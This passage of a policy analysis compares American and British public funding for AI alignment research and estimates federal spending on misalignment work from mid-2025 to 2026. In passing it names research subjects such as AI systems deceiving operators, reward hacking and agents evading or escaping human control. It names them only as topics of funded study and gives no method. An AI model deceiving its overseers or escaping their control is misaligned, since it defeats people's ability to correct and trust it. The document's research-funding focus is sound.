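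Five of the seven members of the fund's advisory board work at US institutions. Four are at universities, and the fifth, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control.

### The Alignment Project and AI Forge

AI Forge is the closest American programme. The table compares its first-cycle rules with those of the Alignment Project.

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
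| Stated purpose | Reduce the risks from misaligned AI systems | Make AI understandable, controllable and robust enough for defence and other national security uses |
| Who may apply | Universities, nonprofits, companies and independent teams in any country; several applications per institution | US universities and military academies; one abstract per institution per cycle |
| Award size | £50,000 to £1 million ($67,000 to $1.34 million), sometimes more | Up to $1.5 million |
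| Length | Usually 6 to 24 months; 4 to 6 months if AISI pays directly | Up to 12 months |
| Computing | Up to £5 million in AWS credits for the fund, plus other support | Cloud services and model credits |
| Publication | Terms vary by funder and project; recipients own their results, but the fund can use them free of charge | Work must be publishable, normally with an open-source licence |
| Money committed | Over £27 million ($36 million) from all funders | $40 million planned |
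| Money awarded | Over £27 million, to at least 60 projects | No awards announced by late November 2026 |

The largest awards are similar in size, but the biggest practical difference is who can apply. Colleagues at one university can all apply to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) without competing for a single place. Start-ups and researchers outside universities can also apply, according to AISI's *How to apply*.

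AI Forge has better rules on openness. DARPA expects results that outsiders can use and change, while AISI decides on publication case by case and warns that private investors may want some work kept confidential. For-profit companies in the Alignment Project may get investment in exchange for shares, which gives the investor a reason to protect commercial secrets.

AI Forge had announced no awards by late November, sixteen months after the Action Plan, but most of the delay came before the competition. Its application deadline had passed only three months earlier, and AISI took more than five months after its own deadline to announce winners. If DARPA and NSF spend the planned $40 million and AISI holds no second round, the American programme will be slightly larger than the British one, though much of its money will go to robustness and other subjects.

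AISI pays its grants monthly in arrears as teams report progress, so recipients would have received only part of the £27 million by the end of 2026.

### Comparing the two institutes

Published comparisons of the institutes' budgets differ mainly because they count CAISI's money differently.

| Source | CAISI's annual funding | Ratio | Implied AISI budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, July 2026 | About $15 million, including half of a two-year loan | Almost six to one | Just under $90 million |
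| Associated Press, November 2026 | $10 million | About eight to one | About $80 million |

The Associated Press figures are from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $1.34 to the pound, the two accounts put AISI's annual budget at about £60 million to £67 million, a gap that rounding and exchange rates could easily explain.

The eight-to-one ratio better reflects regular government funding, because CAISI's loan is temporary, while the six-to-one ratio better reflects what each institute could spend in 2026. If Congress approved the administration's request for $27 million, the ratio would fall to about three to one.

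AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer, and says it has recruited over 100 technical staff. On these figures, it has nearly twice as much money per employee as CAISI, probably in part because it pays for outside research. It is unclear how much of the Alignment Project's funding comes from AISI's annual budget, so adding the two could count some money twice.

### Why the name does not explain the difference

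Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the United States did, so the name change alone does not explain the American position. On 14 February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick renamed the US institute, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI.

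The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project even though its new name and its first grant programme under that name suggested it would leave alignment to others. That programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, opened in March, less than five months before the Alignment Project, and was mostly about misuse and critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI's *Grants* also lists 20 earlier projects on the risks of using AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and energy.

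Ministers and officials in the two countries used "security" to mean different things. In March 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI studies both the abilities a system would need to evade human control and its tendency to take misaligned actions. A government spokesperson later told the House of Lords that the government supported alignment "in particular". Neither of the subjects Narayan named is among CAISI's official tasks, and the centre has no budget for a grant programme comparable to the Alignment Project.

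AISI probably also benefits from its closeness to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. In July 2026, ministers said the institute would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reports. That could protect its alignment work under a supportive prime minister but make it easier for an unsupportive successor to cancel.

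### Is the comparison fair?

The American position looks worse when funding is measured against the size of each economy. The US economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's, so an American fund of the same relative size would have about $290 million. An institute of AISI's relative size would cost at least $640 million a year, or 64 times CAISI's $10 million. These figures show how much more the United States could afford, but they are a poor guide to what it needs, because a good experiment on deception costs about the same in either country and there may not be enough experienced researchers to spend $290 million well.

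A stronger reason for the federal government to do less is that American philanthropies and AI companies already pay for alignment research. Taxpayers' money might do more good in fields with fewer rich sponsors.

OpenAI gave a reason for public programmes when it joined the UK's Alignment Project, saying that companies have no special advantage in many kinds of theoretical and exploratory research, and that independent teams should test ideas that might still matter if today's methods fail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS and Schmidt Sciences are all American and chose to support the British fund, so private wealth does not explain why the United States has no equivalent. NSF's safety programme also had philanthropic backing, which shows that this kind of partnership can work in the United States.

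Both countries also support the field through funding that isn't labelled as alignment research. In the US, this includes the federal grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric. In Britain, UKRI funds university research in every field, and ARIA has a separate programme, Safeguarded AI, on mathematical assurances for advanced systems. Any comparison that includes the Fabric in the American total should include programmes like these in the British total.

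## How much money reached work on misalignment

Federal agencies probably committed about $2.8 million to research directly on misalignment between July 2025 and December 2026, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $0.6 million to $18.6 million. Related methods research might add another $12 million, but that estimate is even less certain. No agency keeps a count, so both estimates combine published award amounts with guesses.

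### Why there is no official figure

Federal agencies report their AI research budgets every year through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives each agency's total for AI and describes six areas of AI research. One of these areas, security and resilience, includes interpretability, controllability and steerability along with AI-driven cyberattacks and data leaks. The supplement shows that DARPA requested $241.8 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, but does not show how much of that was for interpretability.

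The accounting rules don't help identify this money either. NITRD gives agencies examples of what to report as AI research, including research on the "ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals". It lists this as a cybersecurity problem about what an attacker could do with the flaws, although the wording sounds like misalignment.

Official figures for even one agency's AI spending can differ widely, probably because the sources define AI research differently. NSF's fiscal 2026 budget request showed its AI spending rising by 3% from fiscal 2024, to $655 million. The National Science and Technology Council shows it falling by 37% between the same two years, from $824.9 million to $516.7 million. Figures that differ by $138 million on one agency's AI request are unlikely to be useful for finding a few million dollars of alignment research.

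Defence and intelligence spending is even harder to trace. The council lists IARPA as a participating agency but leaves it out of its budget tables, which cover only unclassified research. DARPA's budget lines combine AI assurance with unrelated work such as medicine and microelectronics. Subcontracts, such as those under AI Forge, may also be slow to appear in public records.

### Earlier estimates

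The usual figure for all federal AI research is about $3 billion a year, which SCSP used in September 2024, citing NITRD's data. NITRD put the fiscal 2024 amount at $2.98 billion, based on what Congress had enacted, but the council's newer tables give $3.91 billion for the same year.

Most of the $0.93 billion difference probably comes from defence. NITRD calls the older series "nondefense", although its list of agencies includes several Defense Department offices. The newer tables include $806 million from DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department. The large increase in AI research between the old figure for 2024 and the new one for 2025 is therefore partly a change in bookkeeping.

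There seems to be no published estimate of federal spending on AI safety research. The closest figure is the National Science and Technology Council's 2024 count of agencies working on safety and security, in which an agency with one small project counts the same as one with a large programme.

Private funding is better documented, though mostly by volunteers. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, lists 11 philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total, which counts only its public grants.

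Several of the 2026 figures are extrapolations. For example, the amount listed on Longview Philanthropy's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The compilers doubled the $177 million increase to get about $350 million for the year, which assumes that the second half will match the first. They also warn that some money appears twice, because one funder may give to another.

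In the bulletin, "AI safety" also covers policy work, training courses and efforts to restrict AI, which is the bigger problem for a comparison with federal research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended roughly $34 million in funding in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes 86% of that, or about $29 million, to AI. This figure also doesn't separate an organization's research from its campaigning, because the analyst assigned each of 89 organizations to one or two causes after looking at its website.

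AI companies do not publish comparable budgets for their own safety research. Some people count researchers instead, but that also requires guesswork. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked why it included Google DeepMind but left out other leading AI companies. The analyst agreed to add more of them to one of the lists, and said the share of staff working on safety at some organizations was a guess.

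### A method other people can repeat

Someone who wanted to check or improve the federal estimate could follow these steps:

1. Choose a period and count money on the date an agency commits it. The period here is the 18 months from 1 July 2025 to 31 December 2026. A safety grant that NSF signed in 2023 counts as zero, even if the researchers were still spending the money in 2026.
2. List the programmes. NITRD has a searchable directory of more than 220 federal AI programmes, which users can filter by agency and by subject, including safety and security. It dates from April 2024, so check that newer programmes such as AI Forge are there.
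3. Search NSF's award database and USAspending, the government's public record of grants and contracts. Use terms such as "misalignment", "deception", "scalable oversight" and "reward hacking", and read the abstracts, since keywords alone can mislead.
4. Sort each award by its stated purpose. Ideally, two people do this separately and publish the cases on which they disagree.
5. Count obligations and leave out announcements. For example, UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* reports that the Energy Department has set aside $20 million to launch a fellowship for 100 doctoral students in 2027. Until the department signs agreements with universities, the fellowship counts as zero.
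6. Remove double counting. DARPA, NSF and CAISI might all report the same AI Forge project. A searcher could also count Riverside Research's agreement and then count the university subcontracts it pays for. When several universities share an NSF project, each may have its own record, and adding the project total to those records would count the money twice.
7. Give a low, a central and a high figure. The low figure includes only awards with a published amount and a stated purpose that fits. The central figure is a best guess. The high figure uses generous assumptions that could still be true.

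Sorting by stated purpose sometimes excludes work that sounds relevant. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes research with New York University on benchmarks that could help guarantee the robustness and accuracy of language models. The project's stated purpose makes it general trustworthy-AI research, although a reliable benchmark would be useful to alignment researchers.

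The estimate below follows these rules but uses published award amounts instead of a complete search of federal records. NSF sometimes commits a grant's money in yearly instalments, so some of these amounts may exceed what it had committed by December 2026.

### The estimate for direct misalignment research

| Programme | Low | Central | High | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF grants to individual researchers | $0.6 million | $1.8 million | $6.0 million | One grant found; central assumes three of that size, high assumes ten |
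| NSF AI institutes | $0 | $0 | $0.6 million | No stated work on misalignment; high assumes a tenth of one institute's budget |
| AI Forge | $0 | $0 | $5.0 million | No signed awards known; high assumes ten at the cap, a third of the money direct |
| CAISI | $0 | $1.0 million | $3.0 million | No published breakdown; central assumes two full-time staff, high assumes six |
| Other AI work at NIST | $0 | $0 | $0.7 million | No stated work on misalignment; high assumes 1% |
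| Other DARPA programmes | $0 | $0 | $1.8 million | None has misalignment as its main subject; high assumes one award under a general call |
| Genesis Mission | $0 | $0 | $1.5 million | No such project found; high assumes two small ones |
| Total | $0.6 million | $2.8 million | $18.6 million | |

The NSF grant in the first row is Scott Niekum's $599,969 award for research on human preferences. It turned up in web searches, which probably missed others. Multiplying by three is a guess, but ten grants in 18 months would not be surprising for an agency that made 8,377 awards in fiscal 2025. A full search of NSF's database could provide an actual count.

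Ten AI Forge awards at the first cycle's $1.5 million cap would total $15 million. Three of the 15 challenges on the June list (20%) are direct misalignment research, and that share of the money would be $3 million. The high figure is $5 million because researchers might favour the misalignment challenges, so it uses their proportion on the programme's second list, which is a third. The low and central figures are zero because no award was known by late November, a month before the period ended.

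The share is also a matter of judgement. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice to universities, summarises the aim of the control research as "Ensuring reliable performance", which would make all of it general trustworthy-AI research. The full text of the challenges is the better guide because it names misaligned goals, but an individual project might still be about ordinary reliability.

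CAISI had at most about $15 million for the 18 months, at $10 million a year. It does not publish how its staff divide their time, so this estimate is based on headcount. The better-paid technical posts in its budget request pay about $169,000 a year. Doubling that for benefits, office space and other overheads gives $338,000 a year, or about $500,000 for 18 months. Two people working on misalignment would cost about $1 million, and six about $3 million, a fifth of the centre's maximum budget. Staff spent at least some time on the October guidance on agents that escape their operators' control, so the lower estimate of zero is probably an underestimate.

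The rest of NIST's AI work has a budget of at least $45 million a year, or $67.5 million over 18 months, and 1% of that is about $0.7 million. NSF's AI institutes get about $4 million a year each, so a tenth of one institute's money for 18 months would be $0.6 million. For DARPA, the high figure assumes that one researcher's proposal on misalignment won an award the size of the Maryland one.

The Genesis Mission's first-phase awards are meant to test whether AI can speed up scientific discovery, which leaves little room for research on an AI system's goals. None of the 41 projects with public descriptions is mainly about AI assurance, but the full set of 297 could still include about 20 that are. If a tenth of those were about misalignment, the two projects would receive at most $1.5 million, since each first-phase project can receive up to $750,000.

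The high total requires every generous assumption behind it to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. The low total is also weak, because it depends entirely on how one grant is classified.

### Related methods research

| Programme | Low | Central | High | Reason for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF grants to individual researchers | $1.3 million | $5.3 million | $17.6 million | Low counts the two clearest grants; central and high multiply the three found by three and ten |
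| National Deep Inference Fabric | $0 | $1.4 million | $2.8 million | NSF had $2.8 million of the award left to commit after August 2025 |
| AI Forge | $0 | $0 | $6.0 million | High assumes ten awards at the cap, with six of the 15 challenges in this group |
| CAISI | $0 | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | Central assumes three full-time staff, high assumes nine |
| Other DARPA programmes | $0 | $3.6 million | $18.1 million | 1% and 5% of DARPA's AI research |
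| Genesis Mission | $0 | $0 | $3.8 million | High assumes five projects at $750,000 |
| Total | $1.3 million | $11.8 million | $52.8 million | |

DARPA's row is the least reliable. The agency has published few award amounts for its programmes on explanation and human judgement, so the calculation starts from the $241.8 million it requested for AI research in fiscal 2026, or about $363 million over 18 months at that rate. Either percentage could easily be several times too high or too low.

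Adding the two groups gives a central figure of $14.6 million and a range of $1.9 million to $71.4 million. This range is too wide to conclude much more than that the total was probably below $100 million.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table below starts from the central figure of $2.8 million and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | New central figure |
|---|---|
| Niekum's grant counts as related methods research | $1.0 million |
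| The NSF search missed nothing | $1.6 million |
| Six people at CAISI worked on misalignment, not two | $4.8 million |
| AI Forge signed ten awards at the cap in December, with 20% of the money for direct research | $5.8 million |
| NSF made ten grants like Niekum's | $7.0 million |
| All interpretability research counts | $8.0 million |
| AI Forge's planned $40 million counts in full, with 20% for direct research | $10.8 million |
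| All related methods research counts | $14.6 million |

Counting all interpretability research almost triples the estimate. It adds $3.8 million for NSF grants, which is three times the combined value of Ziyu Yao's and Zhengming Ding's grants, and $1.4 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric. Many alignment researchers would count some of this money, since they use the same methods. But addressing misalignment is not the stated purpose of either Yao's grant or the Fabric. A fair compromise would count only the interpretability projects that test for deception or hidden goals, which would require reading the papers as well as the grant abstracts.

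The choice between counting plans and counting only signed awards matters even more. Including a fifth of AI Forge's planned $40 million nearly quadruples the estimate, even though no additional researchers have received money. It also makes the estimate depend on figures in press releases. For example, ten awards at the $3 million DARPA advertised in June would total $30 million, twice the amount possible under the first cycle's cap.

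The date rule leaves out the two projects in NSF's earlier safety programme that were closest to misalignment. At the average award size, they would together have received about $2 million, or $0.75 million to $1 million for the 18 months if spread evenly over three or four years. Counting money when researchers spend it would therefore raise the central figure to at most $3.8 million, before subtracting the part of Niekum's grant that he will spend after 2026.

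### Staff time, computing and classified work

The estimate includes staff at CAISI but not the officials who run grant programmes elsewhere. If five people at DARPA and NSF each spent a fifth of their time on misalignment research, that would equal one full-time person and cost about $0.5 million. Including them would raise the $2.8 million total by about 18%.

Computing could add more, because AI Forge applicants leave it out of their main budget, according to GovSignals. If ten projects each used $1 million of computing and a fifth of it supported direct research, that would add $2 million. Nothing is added until projects begin, and computing credits donated by AI companies would not count as federal spending, although they would help the researchers just as much.

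The National AI Research Resource accounts for less of the money. If 1% of the roughly 900 teams in its pilot worked on misalignment, and each used computing worth $30,000, the support would total $270,000.

Classified work could be larger than everything else in the estimate. If 1% of the $974 million that DARPA requested for its classified project in fiscal 2026 went to misalignment research, that would add $9.7 million and bring the central figure to $12.5 million. No public evidence supports 1% or any other share. The intelligence agencies have good reason to worry about AI agents that deceive their operators, but they may be studying the problem as a security question or relying on AI companies to solve it.

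Secret research is also less useful to the field because university researchers cannot test methods they don't know about. Even a well-funded classified programme would therefore be a poor substitute for open grants.

### Compared with federal AI spending

The central estimate for direct misalignment research is about $1.9 million a year. The National Science and Technology Council estimates that agencies had $4.19 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025. Of this, $2.36 billion was for research mainly about AI and $1.83 billion was for AI work within other fields, such as robotics and medicine. Direct misalignment research was therefore about 0.045% of the total, or 0.3% at the high estimate of $12.4 million a year.

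The central share rises to about 0.07% when measured against the administration's fiscal 2026 request of $2.82 billion. That figure is probably misleading, because Congress rejected most of the proposed science cuts. Adding related methods research to the fiscal 2025 comparison brings the share to 0.2%.

The Congressional Research Service puts all federal research and development funding at $192.2 billion in fiscal 2025, so AI received about 2% of the total and direct misalignment research received about $1 in every $100,000.

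Annual federal funding for work on misalignment is not clearly lower than it was before the 2025 policy change, because the difference is well within the margin of error. There was little to cut, since even a generous count for 2023 and 2024 came to less than $3 million a year.

### Compared with private funding

If the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is about right, philanthropists gave nearly 300 times as much to AI safety in 2025 as the government committed per year to direct misalignment research, though AI safety is a broader category. If a fifth of the philanthropic money paid for technical research on misalignment, that would be $110 million, about 60 times the central federal estimate and nine times the high one. The one-fifth share is a guess, but even a much lower share would leave philanthropy well ahead of the central estimate.

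A comparison with a single research programme needs fewer assumptions. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 projects in a programme on the science of AI safety, according to the bulletin. Some of the projects may not be about misalignment, but the programme was more than three times as large as the central estimate of federal funding over 18 months. The UK's Alignment Project, which combines public and private money, was about 13 times as large as that estimate.

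The gap may widen in 2026. The bulletin projects that the 11 funders will give more than three times as much as in 2025, largely because of Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation's projected $250 million is particularly uncertain because it is an estimate based on the foundation's plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The foundation's work on AI also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

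Federal money has some advantages over private money, although the size of the private field could be a reason for the government to spend less. Three of the funders on the list, Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, account for about 90% of the money expected in 2026, so many researchers could be hurt at once if one of them changed its plans. The OpenAI Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models some of those researchers would want to test. A federal grant would come from a source with no financial interest in the result, but it would still be exposed to political pressure, as the cancellations of 2025 showed.
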